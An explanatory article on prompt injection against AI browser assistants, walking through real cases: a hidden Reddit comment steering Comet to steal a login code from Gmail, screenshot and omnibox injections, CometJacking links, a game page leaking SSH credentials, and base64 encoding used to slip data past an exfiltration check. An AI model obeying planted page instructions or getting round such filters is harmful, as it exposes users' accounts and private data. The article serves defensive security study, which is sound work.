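# Prompt injection in browser assistants and the requests it causes

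## How a browser's language model reads pages and sends requests

A browser assistant is a language-model feature, built into a web browser or added by an extension, that reads web pages for the user and may act on them. Some assistants only summarise the open page or answer questions about it. Others can also navigate, click and fill in forms, and a browser with this kind of assistant is called an AI browser. According to *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), Perplexity announced its browser Comet in July 2025 and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October.

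Browser assistants often work while the user is logged in to a mailbox, a shop or a bank. Anyone who can put text on a page that the assistant reads can try to steer it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads for the user, and the model follows them. In one case, a comment on a public page led Comet to fetch a one-time password from the user's mailbox. The resulting requests come from the user's own browser and carry the user's own login, and websites' long-standing defences against forged requests let them through.

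### From the user's words to a request

Suppose a user who is logged in to a shop opens the assistant's side panel and asks when an order will arrive. The software around the model must first convert the open page into a form the model can read. It may take a screenshot, sometimes with numbered boxes drawn over the buttons so that the model can pick one by number. It may also pass on the page's tree of elements, called the document object model (DOM), or the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers keep for screen readers.

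A page's accessibility tree is much shorter than its HTML. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, gives the example of a text field labeled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes more than a hundred lines in HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model calls a typing tool with the box's number, 39, and the text to enter. The format also affects what an attacker can hide. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the structured formats can expose content to the model that is invisible or off-screen to the user.

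The software then sends the page description to the model, together with the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions and a record of earlier steps. In consumer products the model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the page's content leaves the user's machine even though the browsing happens locally. The model returns either an answer or a proposed action, such as a click on element 12. The software carries out the action in the browser, captures the page again and sends the new state back. This repeats until the task is done, and the record of earlier steps grows each time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that what the assistant read on one site stays available to it on the next.

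The model proposes a click but never contacts the shop itself. If the click submits a form, the browser builds the web request, looks up the credentials it holds for the shop and attaches them. *Mind the Web* (2025) similarly notes that extensions run inside the user's active session and inherit its logins.

Some visits on a user's behalf don't go through the user's browser. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites in early 2026 and sent a range of automated tools to them. The ordinary chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically fetched the page with a bare request, much like that of the command-line program cURL. Such a fetch comes from the vendor's servers and doesn't run the page's scripts or click anything.

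A cloud browser lies between a bare fetch and a browser on the user's own machine. It is a full browser that the model operates on a vendor's machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked this way and always reached the test sites from the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a network company. Two other tools, Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, connected from many different networks, which Fayolle and colleagues attribute to proxies on American home connections. Tools on the user's own machine used the user's address. For these attacks, the location of the login matters most. A bare fetch has no login, while a cloud browser has one if the user has logged in there. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern both kept cookies from one session to the next.

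### One input for instructions and page text

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a product page. The shop wrote the heading and the price. A stranger wrote the latest review, which includes an instruction to send an email to an outside address. The last digits of the user's saved card number appear further down. An ordinary assistant receives a page description in which the shop's text, the review and the card digits are three neighbouring lines.

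A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data, and the data cannot become instructions unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model instead takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a continuation from all of them. A vendor can put markers around the page text and train the model to give less weight to the text between them. But the model learns this from examples, so the training can fail on wording that the examples did not cover. Zverev and colleagues therefore class such training, along with filters on the input and output, as probabilistic, and cite work in which attackers who adapted to the defence repeatedly got past it.

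Better markers for separating instructions from data would not solve prompt injection, because users often want an assistant to follow instructions on a page. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a task in which the user asked the assistant to complete whatever setup steps an integration guide listed as pending. The list was a legitimate source of instructions, but an attacker had written one item, which would make the service send the account's future billing events to an outside address. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have had to judge which instructions the user would have endorsed.

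In Hossen's other scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on that page, phrased as a routine workflow step, led the assistant to a consent screen where a third-party program was requesting access to the user's account, and the assistant pressed the approval button. The agents were built on the open-source Browser Use framework and used two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Across the two scenarios, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs, but in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note in the same place.

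Hossen then added an instruction that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. The same instruction had cut the figure to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the parties and used the standard vocabulary of access grants, so how well it appeared to work depended on the page's wording. These are small samples from a single-author preprint, and outside the main test the success rate varied with the model and the note, so the result of 73 out of 73 does not establish a general rate for browser assistants. The broader finding is that explicitly stating the rule was not enough to make the model follow it.

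Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it let users choose the name of its output file. A user who had no right to change the billing file entered its name, and the compiler overwrote it without checking whether its own permission should apply to a file the user had named. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an AI browser as "a textbook confused deputy". The comparison fits closely because the browser has the permissions of the user's login but takes instructions from the page.

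### How a website recognises a forged form

Browsers were confused deputies long before they contained language models, and the defences websites use today grew out of that problem.

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" from the host name or adding an unusual port number produces a different origin. Under the same-origin policy, a script that runs on a page from one origin cannot read data that belongs to another, so a script on a hostile page cannot read the user's mail in the next tab.

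The policy restricts reading far more than sending, so a page may still submit a form to another site. That request may carry cookies, which are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser and that the browser returns with later requests to the same site. After a login, a session cookie usually identifies the user. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. If the browser attaches the session cookie, the site may change a password or place an order that the visitor never wanted.

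The oldest common remedy for cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is the anti-CSRF token, a fresh random value that the site puts into each form it serves. The site rejects any submission without that value. A hostile page can send a form but cannot read the site's page to get the token.

Another remedy is for a site to mark a cookie with a SameSite setting, where "site" means the registrable domain and so covers its subdomains. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) describes the three values. With None, the browser always sends the cookie. With Lax, which the paper describes as the browser default, the browser withholds the cookie from requests that other sites trigger, except when the user's whole tab moves to the new page. With Strict, it withholds the cookie in that case too. Lax leaves a gap because loading an address in a tab can itself change something on the site.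 The paper cites a finding that popular websites perform around 10% of their state-changing operations through requests of this simple kind.

A server can also check where a request started. The Origin header, a line that browsers add to many requests, gives the origin of the page that triggered the request, but browsers omit it from some requests and set it to "null" in others. The newer Sec-Fetch-Site header is more dependable, and page scripts cannot alter it. It has four possible values: same-origin, same-site, cross-site, and none, which marks a navigation the user started directly, such as by typing an address. Other headers in the same family, called Fetch Metadata, include Sec-Fetch-Mode, which shows whether the request is a page navigation, and Sec-Fetch-User, which shows whether a user's click or keystroke triggered it.

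With these headers a server can apply a rule that Bernardo and colleagues call the resource isolation policy. For a request r, the rule is:

*reject r if and only if site(r) = cross-site and (method(r) is neither GET nor HEAD, or mode(r) ≠ navigate)*

GET and HEAD are the methods for retrieving a page, while POST is the usual method for submitting a form that changes something. If a CSRF attack is defined as a request with site(r) = cross-site and method POST, PUT or DELETE, the policy stops all such attacks, because each one meets both conditions for rejection. When Google applied the rule to more than 500 of its services, it found that only 3% of endpoints needed an exemption. Bernardo and colleagues found Fetch Metadata policies on only 0.23% of the million most popular websites.

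The User-Agent header is where the sending software identifies itself, typically as a particular version of Chrome or Firefox, without proof. It does not prevent request forgery, because a hostile page's request comes from the victim's real browser and carries that browser's real name.

### The same form from four senders

One example is a form on the shop's site that changes the delivery address for future orders. The user is logged in, the form contains an anti-CSRF token, and the browser submits it by POST. The table compares what the shop receives when each of four parties submits the form. Its entries apply the cookie and Fetch Metadata rules as Bernardo and colleagues describe them, and the last column marks what has been measured.

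| Who sends the form | Session cookie | Anti-CSRF token | Origin | Sec-Fetch-Site | User-Agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, by hand | Sent | Valid | The shop | same-origin | User's browser | Inferred from the rules |
| A script on a hostile page | Withheld if Lax or Strict, sent if None | Missing | The hostile page, or null | cross-site | User's browser | Inferred from the rules |
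| A steered assistant in the user's browser | Sent | Valid | The shop | same-origin | User's browser | Cookie and User-Agent measured on unsteered assistants, the rest inferred |
| A bare fetch from a vendor's server | None | Missing | Absent, or whatever the software writes | Absent, or whatever the software writes | The fetcher's own name, if it declares one | Bare fetching measured, the entries inferred |

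The hostile script fails every test. The vendor's bare fetch fails because it doesn't identify the user's account to the shop. Every entry in the assistant's row matches the user's. A cloud browser in which the user had logged in would have a similar row, except for the network address.

Anti-forgery checks test which site's page produced a request, and the assistant's request comes from the shop's own page rather than the hostile one. The assistant opens the shop's form, types in the attacker's address and presses the button. The shop has put a valid token in that form, and the browser submits it with the other fields, so the model doesn't need to read it. Because the shop's page triggers the request, the browser correctly reports the shop as the origin and attaches even cookies marked SameSite=Strict. Hossen makes the general point that a defence that binds a request to the genuine form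 cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

In the notation above, the assistant's request has site(r) = same-origin and method(r) = POST. The request falls outside the set that Bernardo and colleagues define as CSRF, and the isolation policy accepts it. Their proof that the policy is complete still holds, but it assumes an attacker who can produce only cross-site requests or direct navigations. An attacker who can steer the assistant can also produce same-origin requests.

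If the shop marks its login cookie `SameSite=Strict` and the assistant follows a link there from the hostile page, the browser withholds the cookie from the first page load, and the user appears to be logged out. This can hinder the attacker slightly, but the next click within the shop is same-site, so the browser sends the cookie. The shop could refuse all navigations from other sites, but that would break every ordinary link to its pages from those sites, and an assistant that opened the address directly would probably avoid the block.

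Tests by Fayolle and colleagues give some support for the assistant's row. Each web agent had to submit a form by POST with a session cookie from the first visit and a page identifier that the server generated afresh each time, which is similar to what an anti-CSRF check requires. Claude for Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser, did this on every test site when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.5, and its User-Agent gave the local browser's version. Nobody had steered these agents, but the browser handles a click the same way whatever the agent's reason for it.

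The evidence on the Sec-Fetch headers is weaker. Kang and colleagues recorded them for six agent systems and found no irregular combinations in five. In the sixth, Browser Use, they flagged 89% of requests. Most of the six ran browsers without a visible window, unlike a consumer assistant in someone's everyday browser. The 89% figure should also be treated with caution, because one ground for a flag was a navigation without the Sec-Fetch-User header. That test assumes users start all navigations, but scripts start them too. Whether an assistant's click counts as a user's click for this header may well depend on how the software sends the click to the browser, so a shop would be unwise to rely on the header.

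Hossen's experiment does not fill this gap, since the test server had no login and treated every request as coming from the user's session. Hossen measured whether the model would press the button, and made arguments about the anti-forgery checks without testing them. The experiment did test another kind of check. Before each run, Hossen gave the server a list of what the user's task authorised, and the server compared every approval with the list. The agents followed the planted note as readily as before, but the server rejected the request in all 70 attack runs. Ordinary websites receive no such list. To use this check, they would need a way to learn the user's intentions and to recognise that an assistant was acting.

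It may be easier for a website to recognize an assistant than to tell whether the user wanted the assistant's request. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents, including Comet and Atlas, from human volunteers by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven. But even if a shop knows that an assistant filled in an address form, it still does not know whether the user wanted the new address.

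### Hijacked requests, forged commands and impersonation

The steered assistant's form submission is a hijacked request, meaning a real request from the user's browser that does what an attacker wants. The cookies, the headers and the page that triggered the request are all genuine. The attacker manipulated the model before the browser sent anything.

A forged command reaches the assistant or its service through a channel that the software reserves for the user, so the software treats the attacker's input as the user's. For example, the attacker might pass a message to the assistant from another program in the browser, or make the browser send a forged request to the vendor's service. The model may then respond correctly to what appears to be the user's command. Origin checks can help because they let the vendor test where the command came from. If the command gets through and tells the assistant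 to act on a website, that website receives the same well-formed request as before.

In impersonation, outside software deceives a website by copying the identification of the user's browser or assistant, without using either one. The User-Agent header makes this easy. Fayolle and colleagues noticed that the crawling tool Crawl4AI was replacing its real browser version with an older one when a second value, available to scripts on the page, did not match. An impersonator has no access to the user's cookies unless it steals them. Request signing, in which the sender attaches a cryptographic signature that the server can verify, addresses impersonation directly, but a hijacked assistant's requests would still carry valid signatures.

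## Perplexity Comet and the Reddit comment

In July 2025, the month Perplexity released Comet, Artem Chaikin found that a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant give away access to a user's account. Chaikin was a security engineer at Brave, a rival browser company that was building similar abilities into its own assistant, Leo, and examining other products for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib published the attack in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August 2025.

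The flaw was in Comet's page-summary button. When a user clicked it, Comet sent part of the page to the language model without distinguishing the page's words from the user's. The assistant also kept its browser tools while summarising, so it could open other sites and type into them.

### From a summary to a stolen login code

The attacker needed only an ordinary Reddit account. In the demonstration, the instructions were in a normal comment under a post, behind a spoiler tag, a Reddit feature that masks text until a reader clicks it. A user opened the post and clicked the summary button, then did nothing more. The model read the masked comment along with the rest of the page.

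The assistant first opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address on it. Perplexity's server received a page request with the user's login, as it does whenever someone opens their account settings.

Next the attacker needed a login code. Perplexity lets people log in with a one-time password sent by email, but a user who is already logged in would not normally see the login form. The comment therefore directed the assistant to a variant spelling of Perplexity's host name. The variant led to the same service, but browsers treat a different host name as a different site, so the existing login did not apply. The assistant entered the email address and requested a code. To Perplexity this looked like an ordinary request from a visitor who had not yet logged in. The unusual host name was the only irregularity the server could have detected. Redirecting the browser to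 the standard name would have stopped the assistant from reaching the login form this way, but not from opening the user's mailbox.

The user was logged in to Gmail in the same browser, so the assistant opened the mailbox and read the emailed login code. Google received a request for the inbox with the user's session cookie, moments after a login email had arrived, as it does whenever someone logs in with an emailed code. The assistant submitted no form to Google, so anti-forgery tokens did not apply. The same-origin policy did not help either, because it restricts scripts, not a model that reads whatever the browser displays.

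Finally, the assistant replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code. The reply came from Reddit's own page with the user's Reddit login, so Reddit's checks gave it no basis for rejecting the reply, as with the address form that the steered assistant sent to the shop.

All the requests from the user's browser went to Reddit, Perplexity and Google. None went to a server the attacker controlled, so a company that blocks known malicious addresses would not have blocked any of them. The attacker could read the reply on Reddit.

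Chaikin and Sahib write that the attacker could use the address and the code to take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker's login fails, even with the right code, if Perplexity accepts each code only from the browser that requested it. Perplexity was better placed to catch the theft than Reddit or Google, since only Perplexity would receive a login attempt from the attacker's machine.

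### The repairs

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and introduced a first fix, which Brave found incomplete when it retested on 28 July. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its final test, on 13 August, suggested that the patch worked, and it published on 20 August. Brave then tested again and wrote in a note added to the post that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it a second time. The note was online by 25 August, when Willison (2025) pointed out in *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post with the same title as Brave's, that the fixes had failed.

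Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade news site. Perplexity's and Brave's accounts could both be true if Perplexity had blocked the comment that Brave demonstrated while other wordings still worked. That would also explain why Brave's test of 13 August found no problem and its later tests did, although Chaikin and Sahib do not say what they changed between tests.

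Perplexity already knew of this kind of attack. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security firm to test the assistant before launch, and in April 2025 the firm's testers got the assistant to send a user's Gmail messages to their server. The user had asked only for a summary of a page that the testers controlled. The testers disguised their planted text as instructions for summarising, a security check, a system message or a message from the user. One false system warning worked only because it contained accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

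Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave's attack began with the same request for a summary and gave an attacker the contents of the same mail service. The misspelled warning suggests why such repairs don't last. If a small change in spelling can determine whether the model obeys, a vendor that blocks one wording learns little about whether another will work.

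### Brave's four mitigations

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes that could have prevented the attack. The changes would act at different points between the comment and the reply, and some depend much more than others on the model's judgement.

Brave argued that the browser should keep the user's instructions separate from the page's content when it sends both to the model, and should always treat the content as untrusted. Willison replied, "If only it were that easy!" He knew of no convincing method for making a model tell the two apart. He expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed", and noted that Brave was building such a feature itself. Brave's proposal partly allows for this objection by also requiring the browser to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has received untrusted text.

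That leads to a second proposal, which is to check every action independently against the user's request. The Reddit attack would have been an easy case, since summarising a discussion doesn't require a login code. The comparison is harder when the user has asked the assistant to follow instructions on a page, as in Hossen's setup checklist. Chaikin and Sahib also don't specify what should do the checking. If it were another language model that read the same page, the planted text might mislead it too.

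They also wanted the user to confirm sensitive actions. For example, they said an assistant should always ask just before it sends an email, and should never automatically click past a warning about an insecure connection. Under this rule, Comet would probably have had to ask before it posted the Reddit reply, and the user would have seen their own address and login code in the draft. But most of the earlier steps only opened and read pages, and opening a page can also send data out of the browser. In some of the exploits that Trail of Bits built, the assistant delivered the user's mail by opening a web address that contained it. A confirmation rule has to cover such page visits, but a user who gets a prompt at every visit will soon stop reading them.

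Perplexity later adopted some of this. After the security firm Zenity found further weaknesses in Comet, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Perplexity had introduced stricter confirmation for sensitive actions and a setting that lets company administrators switch off the assistant on chosen sites. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, still considered the weakness inherent in agentic systems.

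The remaining proposal was to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that a user could not enter agentic mode by accident. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs the power to open a user's email when the task is to summarise Reddit. If the summary feature had lacked that power, the planted comment could still have distorted the summary, but the assistant could not have visited the account page or the mailbox, even if the comment had completely misled the model. This makes isolation the strongest of the four proposals for the Reddit case. After attacking several AI browsers, Trail of Bits similarly named inadequate isolation as the root cause in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026).

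Isolation helps less when the user's task requires the mailbox. An assistant needs access to both the mailbox and the airline's site to read a travel confirmation and then check in, but the browser could still block its access to the user's bank account.

### Text in pictures and pages read on arrival

A vendor might try to remove the hidden text before the model sees it. Brave's next findings, which Chaikin and Sahib published in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* on 21 October 2025, showed two ways around such a filter.

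Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Brave put instructions into an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet's software recovered the words and passed them to the model with the user's question, again without distinguishing the two. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. A filter that strips masked or invisible elements from a page's HTML doesn't catch this attack, because the words exist only as pixels in an image. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October.

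Another AI browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted. An attacker could therefore write the instructions in visible text, which a filter for hidden text would miss. Fellou also sent a page's content to the model as soon as the user asked the assistant to go there, even without a request for a summary, so the user had no chance to look at the page first. Brave had reported this to Fellou on 20 August, two months before publication. Brave later published a prompt injection in the browser Opera Neon, which it had held back at Opera's request.

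Advice to users depends on what triggers the attack. Avoiding summaries of pages with comments might protect users from an attack like the one on Reddit, but it would not have helped in Fellou, where merely asking the assistant to open a site exposed the model to the site's content. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers start agentic actions, such as opening sites and reading emails, only when the user explicitly asks for them.

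### How often such attacks succeed

Brave showed that each attack could work but did not measure how often. Seraphic's October 2025 study, *How To Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities with In-Browser AI Fuzzer*, appears to supply rates. It reports that attacks succeeded 73% of the time against features that summarize a page and 71% against features that answer questions about one. Both kinds of feature read the whole page, and users tend to trust their output. The study's only author, Avihay Cohen, is co-founder and chief technology officer of Seraphic, a browser-security company that is now part of CrowdStrike.

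Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. Cohen's tool starts from 248 prepared attack pages in 12 categories. A language model rewrites one of them, the tool opens the result in a new browser tab, and the assistant under test reads it. The attack counts as a success if a script detects that the assistant clicked a planted link that no user would see. The tool then gives the outcome and any explanation the assistant wrote to the model that composes the next variant.

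The search favours pages that have worked before. In 30% of rounds the tool runs a prepared page picked at random. In the other rounds it picks page *i* for rewriting with probability

*P(i) = wᵢ · exp(α · sᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(α · sⱼ)*

Here *wᵢ* is the page's starting weight, *sᵢ* is its success rate so far, and *α* sets how strongly past success counts. Cohen set *α* to 2. If two pages have equal starting weights, a page that has always worked is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be chosen as one that has always failed.

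Counting clicks gives the study a clear criterion, because nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds compromised. But an assistant can click a planted link without reading a mailbox or giving anything away, so a success is much less serious than the theft that Brave demonstrated. The tool also learns from its failures, so its success rate depends on how many rounds it runs and is a poor estimate of the risk from a single visit to a single page.

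A more serious weakness of the reported percentages is that Cohen tested a simplified assistant he had built for the purpose, not Comet or any other product. In his comparison of three attack-writing models, 5, 8 and 15 out of 100 attempts succeeded, and he presents even these as illustrative data. He rates summarising and question answering as very high risk, but bases this on how much page content each feature reads and how much harm it could do. Seraphic's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind its 73% and 71%. It also lists as a finding that the defences of AI browsers and extensions failed 58–74% of the time after ten rounds, but in the study that range is a projection for unnamed products.

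The 73% is therefore not the chance that Comet, or any other browser on sale, would obey a planted instruction. Cohen also had a commercial interest in the result because his company hosted the tool and sold browser protection. The same design could still produce useful rates if an independent group ran it on named products and published the number of attempts. The reasoning about summaries is sound without the percentages, since an assistant has to read text that the user has not read in order to summarize it, and both Brave and Trail of Bits started their attacks on Comet with a summary.

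### Six assistants in June 2026

The problem persisted nearly a year after Comet's release. In June 2026 LayerX, another browser-security company, published a test of five AI browsers and one extension, all of which leaked login credentials. The researchers asked each assistant to play a web-page game that rewarded wrong answers, and the assistant then treated copying the credentials as another move in the game.

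The credentials were for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. They were in a plain text file in a GitHub repository, an online store for program code, and the assistant reached them through the user's login. GitHub therefore received a request from the user's own browser for a file the user was allowed to see. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the file was harmless and that none of the six assistants flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

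LayerX's demonstration copied only the test file, though LayerX warned that a real attacker could target anything in the user's logged-in session. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) makes the leak sound larger by describing the copied data as "saved passwords, session cookies, or private tokens". Session cookies would usually be harder to get this way because websites do not normally display them on a page.

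LayerX had told the vendors months earlier. The table gives its own account of how they responded.

| Tool | Vendor | Date of report | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
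| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

All six tools failed, but LayerX does not say how many times it tried each one, so the result shows only that each could fail. The Comet result may also predate Perplexity's stricter confirmations, which came after LayerX's report of October 2025 and before the publication in June 2026. LayerX does not say whether it tested Comet again in between.

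OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, gave 9 August 2026 as the closing date and reported that OpenAI was moving the browser's agentic features into a new ChatGPT desktop app. The fix in Atlas is no evidence of whether that app is vulnerable. Comet is still available, and according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, Perplexity extended it to Android and iOS a year after its release.

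LayerX recommended that assistants flag any page containing a claim that the usual rules no longer apply. This again relies on the model recognising the deception, and an attacker can look for wording it misses. LayerX's other recommendations depend less on the model. An assistant should ask before it reads from a repository, mailbox or password manager where the user is logged in, which goes further than Brave's example of a prompt before sending. Users should also be able to limit what the assistant can access, and the default settings should be restrictive.

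Disabling browser tools during summaries would have stopped the Reddit attack but not this one, because here the user had asked the assistant to act on the page. Separating user instructions from page text would not have been enough either, since the assistant had to follow the page's rules to play the game. Restricting the assistant to the game's site would have prevented the theft, but it would also have kept the assistant from finishing the game, which it could win only with the credentials from GitHub.

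## Instructions hidden in web addresses

In October and November 2025, three security companies published attacks that put the instructions in a link. Unlike the Reddit comment and the web-page game, these attacks did not require the assistant to read a page that the attacker had written on.

In the web address `shop.example/orders?id=52#delivery`, the host name (`shop.example`) and the path (`/orders`) give the page's location. The query, which begins at the question mark, passes values to the site, in this case an order number. The fragment, which begins at the # sign, usually marks a place on the page to scroll to. When a user opens this link, the browser sends the path and the query, but not the fragment, to the shop's server.

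### A broken address in ChatGPT Atlas

Most browsers have a single box for addresses and searches. If the text is a valid address, the browser opens it. Otherwise, it sends the text to a search engine. If the browser misclassifies the text, the user gets a page of useless search results. Atlas had the same kind of box, but it sent plain text to ChatGPT as a prompt by default, as SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains.

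*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed how an attacker could disguise an instruction as a link. Jordà, who works at the AI security company NeuralTrust, wrote a string that began with "https" and something resembling a host name, followed by an instruction in English. At a glance, it looked like a long link, but a small error, such as a stray space, made it invalid as an address. Atlas therefore gave the whole string to the model as the user's own request.

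The check established only that the text was not a valid address. Atlas then treated the text as a command the user meant to give, even though people often paste links without reading them. This gave a broken link more influence over the assistant than a working one. A working link opens a page whose instructions the assistant is supposed to distrust, while the broken link reached the model as a command that it could carry out with its browser tools. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* suggests that the string got extra trust because Atlas treated it as an address, but in Jordà's account the problem began when Atlas rejected it as one.

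Training a model to resist planted instructions does little against this attack. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions. But the model is supposed to obey the user, and Atlas presented the attacker's words as the user's. An attacker using the Atlas address bar therefore didn't have to fake a user request, as Trail of Bits' testers did when they attacked Comet through a web page. Their fake request included a claim that the assistant was authorised to share personal information.

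The user had to paste the string into the address bar and submit it. Jordà suggested that an attacker could hide the string behind a "Copy link" button so the user would not see it before pasting. Fortune (2025) describes a related demonstration on Atlas that used hidden copy-to-clipboard actions in buttons.

In Jordà's demonstration, Atlas opened NeuralTrust's own website. NeuralTrust's server would have received an ordinary page request, and the site the string appeared to name would have received none. Jordà also warned that such a string could open a fake Google login page or carry an instruction to delete spreadsheets from Google Drive, but did not report testing either. In the second case, Google would have received deletion requests from the user's own session, but only OpenAI, which ran the model, would have received the string that caused them.

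OpenAI had placed some limits on the agent. Malwarebytes' *Atlas browser's Omnibox opens up new privacy and security risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's help page as saying that the agent could not download files, run code in the browser or use saved passwords. Users could also run the agent while logged out, which would have prevented the deletions in Google Drive but not the theft of a password that the user typed into a fake login page.

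Jordà published the flaw on 24 October 2025, the day NeuralTrust found it, so OpenAI had no chance to repair it first. The main recommendation was to parse addresses strictly and refuse anything ambiguous instead of passing it to the model. Refusing the input would have stopped the attack, and the drawback for honest users is an error message when they mistype an address. Strict parsing alone would have changed little, because Atlas had correctly rejected the string as an address. Jordà also proposed that users choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", so that the software would not have to guess which they meant. A further proposal, to block input that mixes an address with imperative language, is weaker because it depends on recognising the attacker's wording.

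OpenAI later changed where typed text could go. In November 2025 it let users make Google their default search engine, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Atlas just got its first major update*. For those users, a broken address would probably have become a harmless Google search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* for 21 January 2026 list, as a search feature, an "Auto" mode that switched between ChatGPT and Google depending on the query. The software again determined where the text went, so a string that contained a request might well have gone to ChatGPT.

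BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reported that Atlas's successor, the ChatGPT desktop app, would include a full browser. OpenAI faces the same design choice if the app's address bar also accepts questions.

### CometJacking

In October 2025, LayerX published an attack called CometJacking that used a valid link. Perplexity lets a link start a conversation with its assistant by including a question in the address's query string. Comet treated that question as the user's, even if someone else had written the link. LayerX used the question to tell the assistant to summarise the user's emails and appointments, encode the summary and send it to an outside server.

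Another value in the query, "collection", affected where the assistant looked for an answer. LayerX found that any value Perplexity did not recognise made the assistant read its stored memory of the user instead of searching the web. As in Atlas, input that the software could not interpret gave the attacker more access, when it should have produced an error or a plain web search. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* quotes a news report that places the malicious instructions in the collection value itself, but LayerX says only that the value switched the assistant to memory.

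The user only had to open the link, and LayerX says a silent redirect from another page would also work. This closely resembles cross-site request forgery, but the usual defences would not have stopped it. If the link was on another website, opening it sent a cross-site GET navigation request. The resource isolation policy accepts such requests, and browsers attach SameSite=Lax cookies to them.

Perplexity could not refuse all such requests without breaking legitimate links that contain questions. It could have put the question in the text box and waited for the user to press Enter. Some users would have pressed it without reading, but they would have had a chance to notice an instruction to send their email to a stranger. Perplexity was also well placed to detect the attack, because queries normally reach its server and the instructions could have appeared in its logs.

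Google had less information to judge from. Some of the data came through connectors, which are permissions that let Perplexity read a user's Gmail or calendar. Google would probably have seen an authorised request from Perplexity, much like the one it receives when users ask about their own appointments.

### Why encoding defeated the check

Perplexity had a safeguard that was meant to stop the assistant from sending sensitive data out directly. LayerX got past it by having the assistant convert the data to base64 first. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. It takes three bytes at a time, which is 24 bits, splits them into four groups of six bits and writes one character for each group. A text of *n* bytes becomes

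*4 · ⌈n / 3⌉*

characters, about a third longer than the original. The letters "ana@ex", the start of an email address, become "YW5hQGV4". Anyone can reverse the conversion, because it uses no key. But the @ sign has disappeared, so a filter that searches outgoing text for email addresses finds none.

LayerX does not describe how Perplexity's check worked, but the result is what one would expect if it searched for data in readable form. A search for the encoded form of a known word would have to cover three versions, because the encoding depends on where the word falls in the groups of three bytes. Decoding base64 before searching would have caught this attack. An attacker could then ask the model to encode the data twice, swap letters according to a rule or spread the text over several requests, and any one method the defender had not anticipated would be enough.

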